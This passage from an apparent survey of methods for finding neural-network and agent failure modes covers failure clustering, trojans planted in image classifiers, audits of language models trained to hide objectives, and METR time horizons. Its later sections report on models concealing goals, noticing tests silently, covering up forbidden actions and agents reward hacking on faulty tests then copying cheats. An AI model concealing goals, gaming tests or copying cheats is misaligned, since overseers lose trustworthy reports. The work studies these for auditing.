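6. For each group, a language model receives a few typical failures, along with some failures from the group's edge. Each edge failure comes with the most similar question that the tested model got right. The language model then describes the mode.

The choice in step 3 depends on a score for each question:

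score = f + β√(log N / n)

Here f is the share of new questions built on this one that the model failed, n is the number of times the program has built on this question, and N is the same count for its parent question. If β is 0.5 and N is 12, a question with 6 failures in 10 tries scores 0.85, while one with 1 failure in 2 tries scores 1.06. The program picks the second because, after only two tries, it is still unclear how many failures it might yield.

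The error description in step 4 keeps failures from being grouped only by topic. The successes in step 6 show where a mode stops. Suppose a model miscounts the working days between several pairs of dates. From these failures alone, we might describe the mode as "errors in date arithmetic". If the model gets similar questions right when the period contains no public holiday, "ignores public holidays" is the better description. Several students in Johnson and colleagues' experiment wanted to make a similar check, and said it would have helped to see the network's results on more than the 20 photographs from each group.

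Huang and colleagues tested 12 models with 100 search steps on each of five benchmarks. The models failed on 31% to 90% of the questions, depending on the model and benchmark. These rates don't apply to ordinary use because the search was looking for failures. DeepSeek-V3.2's failures in the search formed 10 groups averaging 11 cases each, while its failures on existing benchmarks formed 4 groups of about 30. For the five models with published figures, 32% to 50% of cases were classed as noise.

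Human reviewers found that about 94% of the reference answers they checked were correct. Wrong reference answers matter most when the model under test is strong, because they make up a larger share of its recorded failures. GPT-5.2 failed on 29% of its questions. If 6% of the reference answers to all its questions were wrong, and it was marked as failing each of those questions, they would make up about a fifth of its recorded failures, and a group of them could be mistaken for a failure mode.

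The number of groups fell from 16 for GPT-3.5 to 5 for GPT-5.2, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that newer models have eliminated whole categories of error. But the failure rate also fell, from 75% to 29%. With 400 questions per model, GPT-3.5 had 300 failures and GPT-5.2 had 116, or about 19 and 23 failures per group. Most of the decline in groups may therefore reflect the smaller number of failures to sort. GPT-5.2 also had 10 groups instead of 5 when Claude 4.5 Sonnet or Llama-3.3-70B wrote the questions.

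De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2026), in *TOPOMAP*, cluster all test inputs rather than only the failures, so each group has a failure rate that takes into account the similar cases the network handled correctly. When they planted faults in networks, groups containing 9% of the inputs exposed every fault, while the same number of random inputs had a 65% chance of exposing one. They combined groups according to which faults the groups exposed, so the result is stronger evidence that fault-revealing inputs lie close together than that a tester would know where to look.

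### Failures of robots and agents

When a robot fails, the evidence is a recording rather than a wrong answer, so the first step is to explain what happened. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) give a model that can read images selected frames from before and after each failure and ask it for the cause. A language model then sorts these explanations into classes several times, with differently worded instructions each time, merges the results into one taxonomy and assigns each failure to a class.

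In a test on 100 simulated kitchen failures that experts had sorted into eight modes, the explanations agreed with the experts' in 76% of cases, as scored by a language model. The merged taxonomy covered all eight modes, while single runs averaged a coverage score of 0.90. Since about a quarter of the explanations were wrong, the list of modes is more trustworthy than the number of failures assigned to each.

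For a robot that moved through offices, the classes included thin objects and featureless walls. The researchers collected 40,000 more training examples in places with such features, and the failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same number of examples from all over the building reduced the rate only to 34%. This is good evidence that the classes captured something about the robot's weaknesses, because the researchers reduced failures more by using them to choose where to collect data.

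*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaMAST, a method for classifying the failures of software agents. AdaMAST reads traces, the records of what an agent did, and writes a list of named failure codes, such as stopping a chain of reasoning before reaching an answer. It sorts the codes by where a repair would go: the surrounding software, the role of one agent, or knowledge of the task. Four language models then use the codes to label traces that the method has not yet used. If their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, is below 0.75, the method revises the codes and tries again.

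Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement shows only that the codes are consistent, not that they are correct. To check correctness, they used 117 traces that four experts had labelled. Language models using the new codes reached a kappa of 0.68 with the experts on broad areas of failure, compared with 0.52 using an older list of 20 categories written by hand.

Taxonomies for six kinds of task had little in common. Their average overlap was 0.14, the same as for two 20-code lists that share five codes. Some of the difference may come from wording, and comparing two taxonomies made from the same traces would show how much.

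Many of the codes also appear in runs that succeed, so a code is often a sign of trouble rather than a failure in itself. On 17 tasks that an agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed, failed runs had a median of four codes and successful runs had a median of three.

### When different methods give different modes

Gupta and colleagues say that there is "no single canonical failure taxonomy". Cemri and colleagues go further. They think there is no true taxonomy, so they avoid the word "infer", which would suggest that there is one to discover. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) takes the opposite view, that researchers' categories are a noisy approximation of modes that nobody can observe directly.

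Two conflicting taxonomies can both be useful if there are no true modes, but they cannot both be accurate if there are. A hospital could sort the fractures its network missed by bone, to choose training films, or by X-ray machine, to decide which machines' films the network shouldn't read. A tester doesn't need to know whether true modes exist, because a claim such as "The network misses 30% of fractures on films from portable machines" can be tested on a new sample either way.

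The number of modes is partly a choice. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups test questions mainly by which of 18 language models fail on them, and partly by their meaning. Changing the balance between the two gave between 8 and 25 groups. To show that the groups were more than chance, Saban shuffled each model's passes and failures among the questions 1,000 times. The groups never fitted the shuffled results as well as the real ones. But Saban kept the original groups rather than forming new ones after each shuffle, and groups made to fit one set of results will usually fit it better than a shuffled set, even if the original results were random.

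Saban's predictions are better evidence. They concern whether a new model would mostly fail on each group built from the other models. A forecast based on the most similar model ranked a failing group above a passing one 88% of the time, compared with 74% for a forecast based on what most models did.

The share of failures in each mode can be just as arbitrary. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) set out to measure how often 12 language models failed by noticing a necessary detail in a maths problem and then dropping or misusing it. Another language model checked 1,546 failures for several modes and found evidence of more than one mode in half of them. The program put each failure in the first mode that fitted, so the share assigned to the mode under study ranged from 26% to 76% depending on the order in which the program checked the modes. Reporting how often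 modes overlap, and repeating the count in another order, would reveal this problem with little extra work.

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) built its taxonomy with different configurations and found that the common categories mostly recurred, while the differences were mainly among rare ones.

### Other analysts and later versions

Other people should also be able to recognise a mode that passes the test on new cases. Three students described each group in Johnson and colleagues' experiment. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the two programs' groups, such as one of broccoli on pizza, and all three disagreed on 30%. So it is better to have several people describe a group separately and then test each description on new cases.

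Judges can agree that an answer is wrong but disagree about which failure mode it shows. In Beesetty's study, native speakers of 11 languages and the language model agreed almost perfectly on which answers were correct (kappa 0.93), but barely agreed on whether a wrong answer showed the failure mode being studied (0.09). People could recognise the mode, since a second group of native speakers agreed fairly well with the first (0.66). The model's original prompt caused most of the disagreement. When Beesetty gave the model the same instructions as the people, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64.

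Beesetty also looked at where the model and the people disagreed most, and found that the Bengali and Chinese versions of one problem lacked a necessary clause. The models under test had solved the problem as written, but their answers looked like reasoning failures because the answer key assumed the missing clause.

Last, the tester checks whether the mode persists in the next version of the network. The tester draws new cases from the same description, since developers may have trained on the old ones, and compares their failure rate with the network's overall rate. If the overall rate has fallen from 10% to 5% and the mode's rate from 30% to 15%, the new version is better, but the mode is still there, at three times the overall rate. In one long run, Cemri and colleagues' software repeatedly redesigned an agent, and 12 of 28 codes had stopped appearing by the 92nd round.

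Repairing one mode can affect others. In an experiment in *HiBug2*, training a network on cases from one slice improved its accuracy on overlapping slices but slightly reduced its accuracy on the rest. A tester who retests only the repaired mode would miss that loss.

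## Looking inside the network for causes

A tester who has found a failure mode knows when the network fails but not why. Interpretability research looks for the reasons in the network's activations, which are the values its units compute for a particular input. Someone who knows why a network fails might predict failures that no test set contains. An interpretability tool is useful to a tester if it finds or predicts failures that people would miss by looking only at the network's outputs. Researchers measure this by planting faults in networks and checking which tools reveal them.

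### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affected the network's answer. Many methods calculate it from the gradient. Occlusion, a simpler method, covers one part of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 0.9 for "bear". If the score drops to 0.8 when a grey square covers the bear and to 0.3 when it covers the snow, the network is relying mostly on the snow.

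In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's output, depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the last. This destroys the network's ability to recognise objects, so a map that explains its decisions should change. Maps made from plain gradients did change. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular refinement, hardly changed when the upper layers were random, and still outlined the object. An edge detector, which only marks sharp changes in brightness, produces a similar outline without using the network.

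In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested saliency maps on errors with a known cause. They trained two image classifiers to give a wrong label whenever a photograph contained a certain pasted patch. They ran 16 saliency methods on photographs with the patch and measured how well each map matched the patch's position. Only occlusion consistently did better than an edge detector. Five other methods did better on average, but not by much.

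Even a perfect map would have done little to help a tester find out whether the fault existed, because every method needed a photograph with the patch in it, and anyone who has such photographs can already see that the network mislabels them.

### Planted faults in image networks

The patches belonged to a set of 12 planted faults, called trojans. Each one makes the network give a particular wrong label when a trigger appears. Casper and colleagues planted them by altering a small share of the training examples, about 1 in 3,000 for each patch or style and 1 in 1,500 for each natural object. Some of the trojans were:

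| Kind | Trigger | Wrong label | How often it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji pasted into any photograph | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Patch | A strawberry pasted into a photograph of a red wolf | Goose | 92.0% |
| Style | The texture of elephant skin applied to the whole image | Ice cream | 100% |
| Natural object | A fork that happens to be in the photograph | Cicada | 30.8% |

The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points. A standard test set contains no pasted emojis, so it would not reveal the first fault.

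Feature visualisation generates an image that strongly activates a chosen unit or label. It starts with noise and follows the gradient, as an attacker does, but with no limit on the size of the change. If the network has learned to associate forks with cicadas, the image for "cicada" might contain something like a fork, so the method can reveal a trigger without a photograph that contains it. Related methods create a patch that produces the wrong label wherever someone pastes it.

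Casper and colleagues tested nine methods of this kind, two of them new. Each method supplied ten images per trojan, and 100 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options. The best methods did clearly better than the 12.5% expected from guessing, but none raised people's average accuracy above 50%, and none worked in general for the style trojans. Showing people the images from all nine methods together gave the best result, though the improvement was not statistically significant.

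This test was easier than real debugging in two ways. The programs only had to work on a specified wrong label, whereas a tester would have to consider all 1,000 labels. Networks also tend to learn trojans as very strong associations, which makes them easier to find than most natural faults.

### Predicting that a pasted image will fool a network

Researchers have sometimes predicted a failure that nobody had seen by looking inside a network. In 2019 Shan Carter and colleagues examined which internal features an image classifier used to tell a grey whale from a great white shark. One feature that favoured the shark looked like the stitching on a baseball. When the researchers pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network labelled the photograph a great white shark.

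A few chosen successes don't show how often such predictions come true. Casper and colleagues automated the process and ran it thousands of times. Suppose that the goal is to make the network label photocopiers as printers:

1. The program creates ten synthetic patches that cause this error. They are usually hard for a person to interpret.
2. It records the network's activations for each patch near the last layer.
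3. It compares these with the activations for 265,457 small natural images, and keeps the 300 that are most similar. It leaves out any image that the network already associates with printers.
4. It pastes each of the 300 into 50 photographs of photocopiers and keeps the ten that most increase the network's confidence in "printer".

In this case, the ten included pictures of cats. The network should therefore classify a photocopier with a cat on it as a printer, which a person can check with new photographs. Other searches found that adding a cat can change the label from envelope to carton, and that adding a small child can change it from tandem bicycle to tricycle. The second error probably comes from the training photographs, in which tricycles often have children on them.

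The internal comparison greatly reduces the number of network runs needed. Pasting all 265,457 images into 50 photographs would take about 13 million runs for each pair of labels, while testing 300 images takes 15,000. Creating the synthetic patches adds about 20,000 runs.

For each of the 1,000 classes, Casper and colleagues tried to make the network give photographs each of the five wrong labels it most often confused with the correct one. They selected ten images for each pair of labels, 50,000 in all, but only 6.9% of the images raised the share of photographs given the predicted wrong label by at least 50 percentage points. The best of the ten images did so for 19.3% of pairs. These rates may be slightly too high, because the researchers seem to have measured success on the same 50 photographs they used to choose the images.

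For comparison, they also pasted in pieces of photographs of the target object, such as part of a real printer, and 10.4% of these reached the same level. Each pasted image covered about 15% of the photograph, so even a piece of the target object usually failed to change the label.

Predictions for unrelated classes mostly failed. The researchers searched for images that would make the network label clothing as vehicles or traffic signs, an error that matters because the clothing is usually worn by a pedestrian. Only one of 1,000 images reached the 50-point level, although 54% worked on at least one photograph. Internal analysis can therefore suggest specific failures that a tester would be unlikely to think of, but each one needs testing, and most will be weak.

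### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Most research of this kind on language models works with lists of activations, which can contain thousands of numbers for each word. A linear probe is a single-layer classifier that takes such a list as input. Given activations from 1,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, a computer can fit the probe's weights in seconds, and the probe can then label new requests.

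A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few features from a large set. For example, if one feature is the list (1, 0) and another is (0.6, 0.8), the activations (2.2, 1.6) are the first feature plus twice the second. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce the activations accurately while using few features at a time. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and name the feature accordingly, such as "legal language" or "flattery".

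In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested probes for detecting harmful requests, including kinds of request missing from the training examples. A probe on the raw activations was almost perfect. Probes limited to a few of a sparse autoencoder's features did worse, especially on the new kinds of request. The team then reduced its work on sparse autoencoders. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how agents use tools, also found that a probe on raw activations predicted better, but it kept the autoencoder because people can inspect its features.

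A probe can detect only what its labelled examples contain, so it can't reveal a failure that nobody has thought of. This is the main argument for sparse autoencoders, which don't need labelled examples. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) tested it by training models to pursue hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional brand of mousse. The researchers ranked features by comparing conversations that showed the objective with conversations that didn't, and in all six runs the feature that matched the objective came first. But a tester who had those conversations could also have found the mousse promotion by reading them.

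### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

Finding a behaviour is harder when researchers don't know where to look. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to give answers that reward models (programs that score a language model's answers during training) would supposedly score highly, even when users did not want those answers. For example, the model added chocolate to unsuitable recipes because its training documents described reward models as giving such recipes high scores. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

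Those three teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model. Sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data both helped the successful teams, so the result doesn't show how much internal analysis contributed. The researchers also couldn't repeat the exercise with the same people, who now knew the answer.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an agent that can repeat the exercise many times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or fictional reports that described it, and then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit it, which gave 56 models. The agent, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times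 with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

With only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used only text. In one, a helper model wrote many varied openings, which the model under test continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another tool made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and reached 53.2%. Both can expose things that a model has learned to conceal only when it answers as an assistant.

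The internal tools, which included sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and steering, did less well. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model would output if it stopped there. Steering changes the activations instead of just reading them. To steer a model towards honesty, a tester subtracts its average activations on dishonest answers from those on honest ones, and adds the difference to its activations as it generates text. Steering reduced the success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often generated confessions to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time on false leads.

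How much the internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on fictional reports and given the weaker of two kinds of training against admitting the behaviour. With the stronger kind, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger kind, no tool of any sort improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

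One hidden behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. In one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs using conversation alone and in 8 using a sparse autoencoder, whose features for AI governance prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. But with each of two text-only tools, the agent found it in 15 runs. In another case, the autoencoder showed features for competitive programming in a model that cheats on programming tests, but the agent still failed to work out what the model was doing. A more capable agent might make better use of such clues.

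*AuditBench* compares tools fairly on planted behaviours, but these may be unlike natural ones. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its activations in a recognisable way, which may make the behaviour easier for internal tools to find. If so, the comparison is even less encouraging for those tools. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also warns that gains measured on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones.

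An internal tool can also appear useful only because it prompts an agent to ask better questions. To separate this effect from the value of the information the tool extracts, *Pando* (2026) trained models to make decisions by a hidden set of rules. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others, with or without internal tools. When the model explained its rules truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as using any internal tool. The case for looking inside a model is therefore strongest when its explanations are missing or false.

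### Translating activations into text

Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What is the model thinking about?" *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tested oracles on models trained to keep a word secret. The models avoided the word in their text, but an oracle could still recover it from their activations. However, oracles trained on a particular model's activations could develop blind spots for particular concepts. An auditor relying on such an oracle might conclude that a model was hiding nothing because the oracle had never learned to report the hidden concept.

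In *AuditBench*, activation oracles were among the best internal tools and beat ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours. But the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that they have not clearly helped agents that investigate other models.

An oracle learns from questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for known answers by training two language models together. The first turns a list of activations into a short description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. If the description omits something important, the reconstruction is less accurate, so training favours informative descriptions.

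This training does not require the descriptions to be true as a person would read them. The two models could in principle develop a private code, or the first could include a plausible detail that the second ignores. The researchers therefore confirmed their main findings by other methods.

Researchers at Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It revealed cases where the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested but did not write this down. This is one of the clearest examples of an internal tool revealing something that a tester reading only the model's text would have missed. Agents with the tool also outperformed other agents at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without the training data that the three successful human teams had used.

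### A network with 432 weights

All these tools give partial information. A full account of a network would explain everything its weights do and so, in principle, every failure. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows how far away such an account is. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on those that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest.

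ARC counts a network as explained when someone can deduce its accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. The deduction should be at least as accurate as an estimate from random samples that takes the same amount of computation. ARC's methods have met this standard for networks with random weights, but training makes the problem harder.

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 weights and two units, and reads two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The second largest of two numbers is just the smaller one. In a tidied version that ARC wrote by hand, the units finish with the values

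max(0, x₂ − x₁) and max(0, x₁ − x₂)

If the first value is larger, the network answers "first", and otherwise it answers "second". For the numbers 3 and 1, the values are 0 and 2, so it correctly answers "second". The trained network does almost the same, but in some cases the weights it gives the two numbers differ by about 1 part in 2,048. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the error rate from samples would take tens of thousands of runs.

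ARC also has a stricter test, which counts the surprising facts an explanation has to take from the weights. Checking whether a weight is positive or negative counts as one bit, because either answer was possible. The explanation of the smallest network uses about 40 bits, 22 of them for the two near-equalities. ARC considers this a full understanding because training probably had to put about that much information into the weights. An explanation that listed every case would fail this test for a deeper network, because the number of cases grows exponentially with depth.

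The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less understands has 32 weights. The next one it studied closely has 432 weights and 16 units, takes ten numbers as input, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the units do. One stores roughly the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how far the latest number exceeds it. After the numbers 0.3, 1.2, 0.7 and 1.5, these units hold about 1.2 and 0.3.

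Most of the other 11 units have many strong connections, and ARC could not find a simple description of them. ARC built a network by hand that uses the same idea as the five units and is right 99% of the time, but it could not match most of the trained network's units to units in this one. It also could not deduce the trained network's accuracy. Running the network on 10,000 random lists, which takes a computer very little time, gives the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points (one standard error). ARC has challenged other researchers to find a deduction that is as accurate with the same amount of computation.

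### Whether to keep trying for a full account

Until recently, Anthropic's interpretability team was trying to explain much larger networks fully, by breaking them down into understandable parts and describing how these parts produce behaviour. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritises work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Smith and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

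Lindsey's reasons are that a complete account has proved difficult and that partial ones are needed more than before. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text will miss more. Anthropic also has to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend on knowing what the model was responding to when it acted. The company now monitors models in use with systems built on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

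Other researchers think a full account has become more realistic. Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that researchers misread this evidence, and that older network designs and weak tools caused most of the confusion. In 2023, OpenAI researchers could interpret about 1.7% of a language model's neurons. Cammarata's preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, which counts each neuron's positive and negative responses separately, is that about 90% have one main job and 2–4% remain unexplained. These percentages depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis.

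Two studies from November 2026 offer some evidence that individual neurons can be interpreted. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate this neuron would see two unrelated subjects, but its effect is the same in both. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that short descriptions of neurons can predict when they will be active.

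Predicting when a neuron will be active is easier than predicting when the network will fail. ARC could describe five neurons of its 432-weight network quite precisely but still could not calculate how often the network was wrong. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so describing each neuron alone would not show which facts the model gets wrong. ARC doubts that people will ever fully understand large networks. *ARC progress update* (2025) proposes that a computer should find and use an explanation of the network that might be as long as the network itself and make no sense to a human.

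## Testing agents on long tasks, and models that recognise a test

Even a complete explanation of a network's weights would describe only how the network responds to one input. An agent's later inputs depend on its earlier actions, so one early mistake can spoil hours of work. An agent may also copy other agents' actions, or recognise that its task is a test. These effects make an agent's failures harder to predict from short, separate trials.

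### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates each task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Its first paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), used 170 tasks in areas such as software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. For each agent, the researchers fitted a curve showing the chance of success at each task length. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, it was 59 minutes of a skilled person's working time.

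The horizon was then doubling about every seven months. METR updated its figures in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

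A horizon of a week doesn't mean an agent can do whatever an employee does in a week. METR's original tasks all had results a program could score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

### A constant rate of failure

If an agent can do an 8-hour task, it is not obvious why it should fail at a 16-hour one, which may be just two 8-hour tasks in a row. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple answer. The hazard is the chance that an agent fails in the next minute of a task, given that it has not failed so far, with minutes again measured in a person's working time. If the hazard is constant, the chance of completing a task of length t is

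S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. An agent with a horizon of 8 hours has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work but only a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The length at which it succeeds with probability p is

t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For 80% success, this gives 8 × 0.322, or about 2.6 hours. For 99%, it gives about 7 minutes. Someone who needs 99% reliability can only give the agent tasks up to about one-seventieth of its 50% horizon. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon will take about 22 months to reach the present 50% horizon.

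We would expect a constant hazard if a task has many steps, every step has to succeed, and the agent rarely recovers from a mistake. Ord offered this model as a rough description, and it fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable parameter.

People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. With a constant hazard, they would have completed only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks, because 12 hours is eight half-lives. (Ord gives 6.25%, which is the figure for 6 hours.) They may have been better at correcting their mistakes, but the sample also mixed people of different ability, which would produce a similar pattern.

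### How well later data fit

Later analyses suggest that the constant hazard is also wrong for agents. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR found it to be four to six times shorter. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found values of k between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. METR's ratios of four to six imply values of about 0.8 to 0.6, which agree well with Hamilton's range for the models. Ord accepted the result and now thinks the hazard probably declines during a task.

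The change matters most to users who need high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours, the two curves give:

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 16-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Longest task with 80% success | 2.6 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Longest task with 99% success | 7 minutes | 25 seconds |

Neither figure in the last row is reliable. To show 99% success with 95% confidence, a tester would need 299 tasks of that length without a failure, and METR's newer collection has only 228 tasks of all lengths. Human time is also a poor guide to the difficulty of short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks which take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than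 going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Hard tasks or tiring tasks

The falling curve doesn't prove that the hazard falls within a task. Suppose that half of the tasks at every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 32 hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of 2 hours. The agent will succeed on about 45% of 8-hour tasks and 36% of 16-hour tasks. If the hazard were constant and the same for every task, a 45% success rate at 8 hours would imply about 20% at 16 hours. The hazard in this example is constant within every task, but it appears to decline because nearly all the long tasks that the agent completes are easy ones.

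*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that Hamilton's curves are compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Running the same task several times provides more information, because repeated runs agree more often if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model, and some evidence of a rising hazard for several of the strongest models.

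That conclusion assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this kind of assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step used the previous result. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times each at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48. gpt-oss-20b did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain continued to 96. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused the largest part of the drop in both models.

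These were arithmetic puzzles, so the size of the effect may be different for agent tasks. But they show that being part of a longer task can make a model fail at a step it is otherwise able to do. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for the rest as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short chain. Splitting a long task can therefore help, provided someone checks the intermediate result.

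### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A horizon measures success on a single attempt, but many users need an agent to succeed every time. In the earlier example of eight runs, an agent with a 90% success rate would succeed in all eight on 43% of tasks if the runs were independent, or on 90% of tasks if it always failed on the same ones.

METR's data lie between these extremes. Zhao cites a finding that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs had the same outcome in every run, whereas about 60% would have if the runs had been independent. Another analysis Zhao cites found that the horizon for four successes out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. It would be four times shorter if the hazard were constant and all tasks of a given length were equally hard.

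Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose measuring consistency separately from accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth scores 1. An agent with a 90% chance on every task scores 0.64, although its accuracy is the same. Other measures compare the actions an agent takes in different runs, their order and their cost.

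Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. They left out 24 of the original 50 customer service tasks because those contained errors such as wrong answer keys. The models usually chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders. Most coped well with faulty tools, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than the overall reliability score, which improved moderately on the customer service tasks and barely at all on the assistant tasks.

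The consistency part of that score is a poor measure of progress. An agent that always fails on a task scores 1, while a better version that succeeds in 60% of runs scores 0.04, even though users would prefer it. Five runs are also a small sample, since an agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0 but will average 0.2. Reporting the shares of tasks on which every run succeeds, every run fails, and results are mixed is better.

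### Cheating that spreads among agents

Repeated runs test one agent working alone, but developers increasingly use teams of agents that build on one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when one agent in a team cheats. In 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade the trick needed to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault.

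In the main experiments with the model gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, which labelled code that passed the tests as accepted. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. A further experiment showed that this increase was caused by a single sentence telling the teams that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while 4 of 68 agents in a team cheated without it.

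Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left its working code for passing the faulty test in the record, 59 of 172 agents (34%) still cheated.

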